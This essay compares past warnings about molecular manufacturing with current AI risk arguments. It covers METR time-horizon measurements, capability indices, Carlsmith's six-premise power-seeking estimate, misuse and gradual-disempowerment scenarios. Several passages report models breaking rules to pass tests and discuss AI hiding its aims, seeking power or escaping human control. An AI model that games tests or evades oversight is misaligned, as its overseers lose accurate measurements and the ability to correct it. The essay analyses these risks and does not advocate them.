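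A binding protein only has to recognise another molecule and hold on to it. A protein in a molecular factory would have to hold a reactive molecule at the right angle, bring it to the right place, let go at the right moment and return for another. It would have to do this in step with many other parts, under instructions that someone could change to make a different product. Laboratories can test binders separately and throw away the failures, but those tests don't show whether a hundred good parts will work together.

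The next step is from protein machines to rigid ones that can work without water. Open Philanthropy found that Richard Jones was sceptical about this step in particular, although he thinks the soft pathway is the more promising of the two. Advances in protein design do little to address his doubt, which is about what even better proteins could build.

Drexler expects design to be the bottleneck again, with AI setting the pace. Early experience with automated laboratories suggests that making and testing things will also take time. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), a model connected to a laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks proposed experiments, ran them and used the results to choose the next ones. It cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. But The Decoder points out that all the results came from one protein and one production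 system. When the researchers tried twelve other proteins, a common detection method detected only six of them. People still had to handle the chemicals and improve the procedures, and because of a unit conversion error, one plate contained only sugars.

Forecasts for the whole route vary widely. Drexler and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that, with substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed, molecular manufacturing powerful enough to be dangerous might take less than a decade. The other three experts Open Philanthropy interviewed expected it to take longer. In 2022 a researcher with a relevant doctorate, who had spent about nine months on the subject, made what he called a wild guess that advanced nanotechnology had a 4–5% chance of arriving by 2040. He put the chance of it arriving by then and before transformative AI at 1–2%. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the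 world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought the field had made perhaps a tenth of the necessary progress in 35 years, and that the early steps had too few commercial uses to attract investors.

These numbers predate the Ottawa experiments and the latest protein designs, so they may be somewhat low. The gap between them still shows that much of the estimated chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 came from the possibility that AI would speed it up. The nanotechnology warning could therefore come true late, because of AI, as some AI takeover scenarios assume. The two technologies are not as separate as the argument from precedent requires.

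### Where the technological horizon lies for AI

By contrast, AI companies have products to sell at every stage, and those products already do some of what people worry about. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model can work directly in professional software, inspecting data, exploring results and helping researchers decide what to investigate next. The model can also find unknown security flaws and write programs to exploit them, well enough to meet the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. This helps both people who want to repair the flaws and people who want to break in. Nothing on sale in 2004 had even a weak version of an assembler's dangerous abilities.

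Present abilities still do not settle what future systems will be like. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar defines a technological horizon as the range of possible worlds that we can understand reasonably well from what we know now about AI and society. We need both kinds of knowledge. Almost nothing limits what we can suppose about a purely hypothetical AI system, and if we also imagine a different society, we have to invent its economy, laws and customs before we can say what the system would do there.

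Within the horizon, Lazar recommends asking what hazards and opportunities would arise if plausible extensions of today's systems gained particular abilities, rather than predicting how the world will go. Language model agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, might stall because they remain too unreliable. They might learn to do whatever a competent person can do with a computer, or they might overtake people at everything. Lazar can study all three possibilities without knowing which will happen. This lets him say something useful about the consequences while making clear that they are conditional, as Nordmann wanted.

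Lazar uses "transformative AI" to mean systems that have unprecedented abilities and rapidly change almost every part of society, which are harder to picture than today's agents. He thinks ethicists can reasonably study transformative AI if it will come from systems relevantly similar to the ones we have now, and if the rest of the world will look more or less as it does today when it arrives.

Molecular manufacturing did badly on the first of these in 2004. Nobody could learn about assemblers by studying the nanoparticles in sun cream, and researchers had barely begun to make chemical bonds with scanning probes. Even now, people can learn about single reactions from the Ottawa experiments, but not about how a factory would behave. As for the second, a technology that may be many decades away will probably arrive in a very different world.

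Lazar answers yes to both for AI. He sees a real chance of transformative AI within about ten years, and expects it to resemble present systems at least as closely as DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, resembles OpenAI's much older GPT-2. Today's leading companies would probably build it, and society's broad structure would still be familiar.

The GPT-2 comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. GPT-2 and R1 have similar architectures, but someone who had studied only GPT-2 would have had trouble foreseeing what R1 could do. The similarity helps researchers experiment on the technology and change it, but it doesn't guarantee that they can predict its abilities. This is a particular problem because Lazar's own definition includes abilities that are hard to anticipate. He accepts that reasonable experts disagree about where the horizon lies.

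One objection is that present methods cannot produce the feared technology at all. Lazar describes a version that he considers plausible for earlier language models. These models produced text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and spent the same amount of computation on each, whether the whole conclusion depended on it or it was only a choice between "a" and "the". They also had to continue from whatever they had already written, so after a mistake they tended to build on it. If good reasoning requires spending more effort where it matters and going back over mistakes, there was a limit to how well these models could reason, and making them larger would not remove it.

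Lazar replies that reasoning models largely escape both limits. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to teach a model to write out extra tokens while it works on a hard problem. It can then spend longer on difficult parts, return to a decision and choose differently. The underlying system still produces one token at a time, so this extended the existing technology and did not require a new one. Lazar does not expect unlimited returns from the method. There may be other limits nobody has identified, just as Drexler's route still has obstacles after protein design. But critics had named two specific barriers to progress in AI, and developers got past them within a few years.

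A second disagreement is about how fast AI will spread. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as a Normal Technology* (2025) that research usually takes a long time to become useful products. If so, society may have time to watch and adjust. Lazar agrees that some uses will lag but expects others to arrive almost overnight, because every sector already depends on software that companies can update remotely. By 2010, research on predicting clicks could reach 700 million Facebook users within months of appearing at a conference. Start-ups have also built products on the assumption that models will improve, so those products can use new abilities as soon as they exist. An assembler would have had no such customers waiting, and its makers would first have had to build the factories.

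If future AI systems will resemble present ones, then people who warn about AI have to accept evidence that present systems are controllable as evidence against their warning, just as they can cite misbehavior in support of it. A warning written before language models existed, about a machine of quite different design, is not supported by the success of language models alone. Its author has to show that the argument applies to the systems that companies are building.

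## What a measured trend adds to a warning

People who warn about AI can point to charts of its progress. The best-known chart has convinced many people that AI is improving exponentially, and the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt has compared it to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the Keeling Curve measures a gas directly, whereas the AI chart shows a statistical estimate that people can criticise and improve. The comparison still deserves attention because the response to global warming, which Nordmann treats as a model of real foresight, also began with evidence of a trend.

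### Measuring a model in hours of human work

The chart comes from METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley that tests AI models. It shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete about half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert, not by how long the model runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group calculates time horizons.

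METR first measures how long people take to do a set of tasks. Its main collection has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with full instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, so a single slow attempt has less influence than in an ordinary average. About four people typically try each task. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

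Next, METR gives the same tasks to an AI agent, meaning a model together with software that lets it use tools. The agent makes six attempts at each task. METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here a is higher for more capable agents, and b is how sharply success falls each time task length doubles. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so log₂(t) equals a/b and the time horizon is 2 to the power of a/b.

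The result is about four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. GPT-5's success rate varies widely among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. It also couldn't replace an employee for two hours, because METR's timings come from people who are new to the task, and someone who already knows the project would usually be faster.

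Finally, METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates and calculates how long the horizons take to double. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set, it found a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019 and about 131 days for models released since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a later estimate of 129 days for the recent period, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158.

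METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from four-minute tasks to 40-hour ones takes about nine doublings, and AI models did it in under four years.

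### How uncertain the horizons are

The growth rate is much better established than the horizon of any particular recent model. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so few tasks remained that could set an upper limit on its horizon. In a post quoted by Understanding AI, METR's David Rein urged people to take the noise in the measurement seriously. METR now warns that the older collection cannot give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

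Long tasks are also harder to time. Only five of the 31 long tasks in that collection had timings from people who did them.

Cheating also makes the measurements less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had broken the rules to pass. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if those runs count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. According to R&D World, discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, or from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust.

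The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves because many errors affect all the models alike. If every human timing were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too long by the same factor, and the doubling time would not change. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), checked this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by allowing for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts.

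METR may have recruited stronger professionals for the harder tasks, though this has not been tested. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem when they reanalysed 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, but in the data, longer tasks were hardly any harder between 2 and 30 minutes. Improving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth in time horizons may have come from models passing through this easier range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth has been exponential.

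### An index and a set of puzzles

Time horizons are easy to understand but cover a narrow range of work. The research group Epoch AI covers a wider range with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale. Like METR's method, the index uses item-response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. A model scores highly if it does well on tests that other models fail, and a test counts as hard if only able models do well on it. Because Epoch doesn't convert the result into hours or any other outside unit, the index can include very different tests, but a score means little on its own.

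In *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record score of 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch had estimated in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain equaled about four months of progress at that rate.

One measure's steady rise in points is compatible with the other's repeated doubling, because under METR's formula, adding a fixed amount to a model's ability multiplies its time horizon by a fixed factor. The agreement between the two measures is reassuring, but it is not independent confirmation, since both rely on tests with clear answers and could share the same distortions.

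Progress on the index may also have sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, which makes the estimate harder to check.

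The steepest rise is on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

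These results make it hard to argue that models can only repeat what they have seen, but they are less useful as a trend. A score that has reached 100% cannot rise, and a 30-point difference between two setups for the same model shows how much the score depends on the software around the model. Developers also turn their attention to a new benchmark, so models might score near the bottom again on the next hard test.

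### What advocates of assemblers could have plotted

Molecular manufacturing had no comparable record. Spending on nanotechnology rose, but most of it went on materials. The parts of computer chips kept shrinking, but chip makers achieved this by improving the bulk methods that Drexler wanted to replace. A relevant chart would have shown something like the number of atoms researchers could assemble by mechanosynthesis, or how quickly and reliably they could place them. Researchers would have had little to add to it during the long experimental "dark age" after 2003.

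Advocates of molecular manufacturing still predicted when it would arrive. Kurzweil based his date of 2025 on general curves of technological progress, while Freitas and Merkle based their date of 2030 on theoretical designs and a research plan. Neither date could come from a measured trend in what people could build, because that work had barely begun.

Two results form a crude series in hindsight. The Japanese team of 2003 put back single silicon atoms, and in 2026 Cowie and colleagues drew their X with 18 carbon atoms. The number of atoms placed doubled a little over four times in 23 years, or about once every five and a half years. At that pace, reaching the roughly four million atoms of the assembler arm in *Nanosystems* would take about another century.

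That figure is not credible. It rests on two data points, which any number of curves could fit. The X consists of separate pairs rather than a single object, and a machine with thousands of probes working in parallel could make the old pace irrelevant. The calculation is useful only as a comparison with AI, for which METR has dozens of measurements over seven years. A forecast that extends METR's data may be wrong, but it would follow a measured trend.

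### Forty bits a minute

Nordmann's *If and Then* discusses such a case, and its forecast can now be checked. Brain–computer interfaces let people who could not move spell out words on a screen by concentrating. The interfaces could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, by 2006. According to draft minutes from a workshop that year, communication might reach a speed similar to natural speech by 2020, "assuming a similar rate of progress".

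The date does not fit the data if this was an exponential forecast in the spirit of Moore's law, as Nordmann took it to be. An increase from 2 to 40 in 48 months is a factor of 20, or 4.3 doublings, which means one doubling about every 11 months. People converse at about 160 words a minute. At six characters to a word, including the space, and eight bits to a character as in Nordmann's figures, that is 7,680 bits a minute, or 192 times the speed of 2006. Reaching it would take 7.6 more doublings, which at 11 months each would have ended in 2013.

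| Assumption about growth after 2006 | Words a minute in 2020 | Year of conversational speed |
|---|---|---|
| The same number of bits added every year | 4 | about 2800 |
| Doubling every 22 months | 160 | 2020 |
| Doubling every 11 months, as in 2002–2006 | about 30,000 | 2013 |

The workshop's date requires a doubling every 22 months, which is half the measured rate and close to the two years of Moore's law. The minutes give no calculation, so the participants may have expected progress to slow down or just chosen a date that sounded reasonable. Either way, the phrase "a similar rate of progress" was vague enough to mean anything from 4 to 30,000 words a minute in 2020.

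Speech implants arrived somewhat late. In 2021, *Neuroprosthesis for Decoding Speech in a Paralyzed Person with Anarthria* (Moses et al.) reported that a man had communicated at about 15 words a minute with a vocabulary of 50 words. In 2023, *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett et al.) described an implant that reached 62 words a minute with a vocabulary of 125,000, though it got about a quarter of the words wrong. A patient could therefore communicate at roughly two-fifths of conversational speed three years after the date the workshop had given. Measured from 2006, the speed had doubled about every 33 months.

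A strict exponential would have been a terrible guide, since it put conversational speed a decade before anyone had got even halfway there. The workshop's own date was too early but not absurd. Someone who dismissed the whole idea in 2006 because the extrapolation was poor would have been wrong about where the field was going.

Nordmann had a better reason for doubt than the shape of the curve. He argued that no current trend led from controlling a device by concentration to a speech-like communication of thought. A thought has meaning, and on some theories meaning exists between people rather than inside one person's brain. If so, spelling faster with such a device would never turn into reading thoughts.

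The implants don't refute him. Those of 2021 and 2023 record activity in brain areas that control speech while a person tries to say a word. Software turns the signals for attempted movements of the lips, tongue and jaw into speech sounds, and a language model predicts the likely words. Anyone whose brain produces these signals has already decided what to say. In 2025 Kunz and colleagues came closer to thought by decoding sentences that people only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy (*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*). But that is still silent speech, and a thought that someone hasn't put into words still can't be decoded.

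The workshop minutes, however, had predicted only a speed similar to natural speech, and to communicate quickly, patients did not need a machine that could read thoughts. Nordmann's objection was sound only against a harder goal that he had added to the forecast. The forecast was weak for a different reason, because the faster implants depended on recording from the speech areas and on better software, and nobody could have predicted whether or when those advances would come by extending the spelling devices' curve.

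Both mistakes are easy to repeat with AI. A forecaster can assume that a trend will continue at the same rate even when further progress requires a new method. Or a sceptic can show that present methods will never produce consciousness or real understanding, and overlook that the warning didn't depend on either one.

### Whether the tests measure the right thing

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Developers can most easily improve models on this kind of work, because reinforcement learning requires a way to recognise success. Much of an employee's work is harder to specify and check, such as deciding which problem is worth solving, noticing that the instructions are mistaken, or judging whether a result is interesting.

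In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. When graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and prefer their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch's staff judged work they know well against their organisation's particular standards, so the results may not apply to other offices. But models with nearly equal scores on the index can clearly differ a great deal in usefulness.

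METR found a similar gap when it added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR placed newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models' judgement seems to be improving but lagging behind their coding.

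*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), compares the charts with data from inside OpenAI and Google on how well models handle the work that staff give them. Naam thinks the gap discredits the charts. Extending METR's series with Epoch's index gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best model in September 2026. That is 133 times Naam's estimate for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate for Google (about 9 minutes). Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the charts predict.

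A factor of more than 100 is too large to ignore, though some of it may come from the comparison itself. The 26.7 hours was converted from another scale, not measured directly. An 80% standard is also hard to meet if some of the tasks are impossible. If one in ten of the jobs that staff hand over were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its horizon would look short however capable it was. Naam's figures are strong evidence against reading a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of ordinary office work, but weaker evidence that models cannot do long tasks at all.

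A benchmark that scores each question separately can also make a model look more dependable than it would be in a job that requires several correct answers in a row. If a model gets 98% of easy questions right and its mistakes are independent, it will answer ten in a row correctly only about 82% of the time.

How much an AI model's reliability matters depends on the danger. Someone who uses AI to break into a computer can try a hundred times and needs to succeed only once, so the model's best performance matters most. A hospital that lets AI adjust doses has to worry about the model's worst performance. An AI system trying to escape human control might need a long series of steps to go right without anyone noticing, so unreliability would protect people while it lasted.

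### From a line on a chart to harm

Even if time horizons track an important ability, somebody still has to decide how far to extend the trend line. If a model can do a 40-hour task now, it is between five and six doublings away from a task that takes a full working year of 2,000 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach that length in about 20 months. At the slower rate for the whole period since 2019, they would need about three years. Both calculations use METR's data and assume that the trend will continue.

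METR chose an exponential because it fitted the measurements up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. It rejected an S-shaped curve because it saw no sign of growth slowing. But METR also explains that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, and that small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of where the curve will level off. The measurements therefore cannot rule out a slowdown soon after the last point. A forecast also needs other evidence, such as how much more computing power companies can buy and whether the next gains will come from extending present methods.

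Extrapolation can also be too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, used the historical trend to predict the longest time horizon at the end of the year, and she describes the result in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. The best model measured at the time had reached about five hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours only weeks later, and by November the reported figure was about 40 hours, at the top of her range with a month left in the year. The November figure came from a revised collection of tasks, so it isn't exactly comparable with her forecast. Brain–computer interfaces fell behind their curve, but this case suggests that such curves don't always overestimate progress.

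Time horizons, Epoch's index and ARC-AGI-3 all measure capability, not risk. Physicists can calculate how much warming a given concentration of carbon dioxide will cause, and then estimate the damage. No comparable theory converts hours of time horizon, or points on an index, into a probability that anyone will be hurt.

METR separates its time-horizon measurements from its judgements about what a model can do. Although GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was extremely uncertain, METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work and could not fully automate AI research. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that Mythos could fully automate AI research. Those judgements also drew on information from the companies that no chart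 could have supplied.

Measurements of capability are more useful for ruling dangers out than for showing that they are likely. A model that cannot write a working attack on a computer network will not carry one out, whatever its goals, so a low score on a good test of that ability is reassuring. A high score removes that reassurance but does not show that an attack is likely, because that depends on who uses the model, what safeguards surround it, and whether it does what its users ask. METR's chart would show two models with the same time horizon at the same height, even if one reliably followed its instructions and the other worked around any restriction that got in its way.

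## Which disputed assumptions each warning depends on

A capable machine does not necessarily cause harm, so every warning also makes assumptions about how the harm would come about. People dispute most of these assumptions. The warnings about molecular manufacturing all depended on the same assumption about chemistry. The warnings about AI share fewer assumptions, but the ones they share are harder to test.

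### One claim about chemistry

Advocates of molecular manufacturing warned that self-copying machines might escape, that a hostile state might mass-produce new weapons, and that factories able to make almost anything might ruin whole industries. Drexler stressed the military danger in his 2003 exchange with Smalley, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that in a competitive world, failing to develop the technology would be "equivalent to unilateral disarmament".

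All of these disasters require general mechanosynthesis. The machines would have to carry out many different reactions by holding molecules in the right positions, including every reaction needed to make their own parts. Otherwise there would be no self-copying machines that could escape, and no factories that could arm a state or undercut an industry.

Smalley argued that Drexler's tools would either work like enzymes and need water, which would limit the range of materials, or work dry and need a chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler replied that controlling the position of molecules could do much of what water and enzymes do. He argued that a machine that keeps molecules apart until they are meant to react would prevent most unwanted reactions, and that if one reaction failed, the designer could choose other conditions or another product. In his closing letter, Smalley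 agreed that a robot arm could make two molecules react by pushing them together, but he thought it would usually be the wrong reaction. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Smalley had already written before this exchange, in his 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, that such robots would "never" arrive. If he was right, the warnings about escaped machines, weapons and ruined industries all fail for the same reason. A danger from engineered life would remain, though this warning is about biotechnology and needs separate evidence. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that Smalley's arguments were objections to mechanosynthesis and not to self-replication, which bacteria already do.

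The Ottawa experiments of 2025 and 2026 show that Smalley's list has some entries, but still far too few for a machine to make its own parts. The claim that all the warnings depend on therefore remains unproven.

### Loss of control in six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, set out a premise-by-premise argument about whether, by 2070, AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how power over people would help those plans succeed. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise by assuming that the earlier ones are true.

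| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use will seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
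| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises.

Progress in AI since 2021 bears mostly on the first two premises. Raising both to 100% because of that progress would bring the total to 9.9%. Raising it further would require evidence about the other four premises, which are mainly about how hard it is to make such systems safe and how well people would respond when one misbehaved. A reader who expects safety to be easy, and lowers the third premise to 5% while keeping the original estimates for the rest, gets a total of 0.6%.

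Carlsmith was torn about several of these estimates. For the third premise, he thought that training might remove much of the power-seeking and that tests would expose many failures. But he also thought that a system might hide its aims, or that its developers might use it despite the risk because it was so profitable. The fifth premise covers an enormous gap. It starts from a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and a world that had suffered that much might ban the systems responsible. Countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and people have refrained from cloning humans, although someone looking only at the incentives might have predicted otherwise.

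Multiplying the probabilities of the premises can give too low a total. If an author, out of caution, puts no step above 90%, a ten-step argument cannot score above 35%, however strong it is. The conclusion can also be true even if one of the premises is false, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for that. When he tried optimistic and pessimistic figures, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The 5% is therefore a poor guide to how worried anyone should be. The list of premises is more useful, because two people who disagree about the total can use it to find the premise they disagree about.

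*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument further, into claims that researchers can assess separately. These include the claims that some AI systems will be able to distinguish training from use, that some will develop goals that conflict with human ones, and that some systems with such goals will seek power. Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. For example, a model that cheats on a test has done something its developers did not want, but it has not sought power.

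### Dangers that need no rogue system

People could also do great harm with an AI that obeyed them perfectly, a possibility Carlsmith leaves out of his estimate. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) imagines a doomsday cult member asking a superintelligent AI, one that outperforms people at virtually any mental task, to design a deadly virus and help release it. For this to end in catastrophe, somebody must want to attempt it, the AI must help, such a virus must be possible, and society's other defences must fail.

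The first assumption is the least doubtful. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training, and it tried repeatedly to use chemical and biological weapons. On the second assumption, Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. Nobody knows whether the imagined virus could exist. Nielsen thinks the sceptics' best argument is that society's other defences, such as police, controls on laboratory equipment and screening of genetic orders, might stop the cult, and that the defenders would have AI too.

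Nielsen's larger argument is that the danger lies in the power AI confers, whoever uses it. A deep understanding of nature helps people both to build and to destroy, as quantum mechanics led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons. Superintelligent AI would speed up both kinds of discovery, and might lead to what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. His candidates include mirror bacteria, built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which might spread unchecked because immune systems failed to recognise them. If such a recipe exists and becomes widely available, it matters little whether a person or a machine uses it.

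Rejecting every story about rogue machines therefore does not answer Nielsen's argument. He also concludes that work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, may bring the danger closer if it comes from the systems' power rather than their disobedience. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment technique that trains models on people's judgements of their answers, made ChatGPT polite enough to become a popular product, and ChatGPT's success helped to start a race for more powerful systems.

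Like the molecular manufacturing warnings, this argument depends partly on a fact about the physical world that nobody has established. Nielsen says that we don't yet know of any recipe for ruin. But Drexler's critics had only one technology to refute, whereas Nielsen's recipe could involve a virus, a bacterium or something nobody has thought of. He admits that the arguments are still at the "toy model stage" and compares them with climate science in the early twentieth century, when leading scientists reached opposite conclusions from different simple models. Satisfactory climate models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s. By Nielsen's own account, his argument does not yet have the kind of support that Nordmann admired in the case of global warming.

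*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a danger that requires neither a malicious user nor a power-seeking machine. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and states need human work. A government funded by taxes on wages has reason to keep its citizens productive and reasonably content. If AI could do nearly all jobs better and more cheaply, firms that kept human workers would lose to firms that replaced them. Wages would shrink as a share of income, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could spend their gains on influencing laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to stop.

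In a mild version, people stay rich but lose their say in what the economy is for. In a severe version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. Making each AI system obedient would not prevent either outcome, because every system might be doing what its owner asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore proposes remedies that mostly involve managing how society adopts AI and meeting the needs of people who lose their livelihoods.

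The most disputed premise here is political. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society moving towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People react to what they think is coming, as bank customers do when a rumour starts a run. They form movements, press for laws and change what they buy. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and answered that economic pressure would weaken the political and cultural means of resistance. This is a reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but Carlsmith's examples of nuclear power and cloning show that it sometimes succeeds. Jedlička still sees a danger, because he thinks the worst disruption may come from conflict over AI before the most advanced systems arrive.

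### Adding the routes together

A warning with several routes to disaster can survive the failure of one of them. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is one minus the chance that they all fail:

total = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × (1 − p₄)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that four independent routes each have a 5% chance of leading to disaster. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. So a person can think each route unlikely and still think the overall risk is considerable.

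Suppose instead that all four routes depend on the same premise, that the premise has a 50% chance of being true, and that each route has a 10% chance if it is true. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, and the total hardly changes, at about 17%. But refuting the shared premise would rule out all four routes.

| Chance of the shared premise | Chance of each route if it is true | Total now | Total if someone proves it | Total if someone refutes it |
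|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared premise | 5% | 18.5% | – | – |
| 50% | 10% | 17.2% | 34.4% | 0% |
| 10% | 50% | 9.4% | 93.8% | 0% |

The warnings about molecular manufacturing all assumed that general mechanosynthesis was possible, which Smalley disputed. His objection therefore applied to every disaster on the list, no matter how many were added.

The AI routes are less closely tied but far from independent. Nielsen's argument covers both the cult's virus and a takeover by rogue machines, so counting it as a separate route would count those dangers twice. The routes also share some defences. Governments that learned from one serious accident might get better at preventing the other dangers, while a slow response to one danger would probably mean a slow response to others.

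### How capable the AI has to be

The closest counterpart to mechanosynthesis in the AI warnings is the premise that AI will become extremely capable. If that premise is false, most of the routes to harm in those warnings would not be possible, but some routes require less capability than others.

Nielsen makes the strongest assumptions, positing systems that surpass people at virtually every mental task and can also act in the physical world. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI eventually competes with people in almost every role, but their argument doesn't require a sudden leap or a single brilliant machine. Carlsmith's argument requires systems that beat the best people at only some of the tasks that bring power, even if they are very bad at others.

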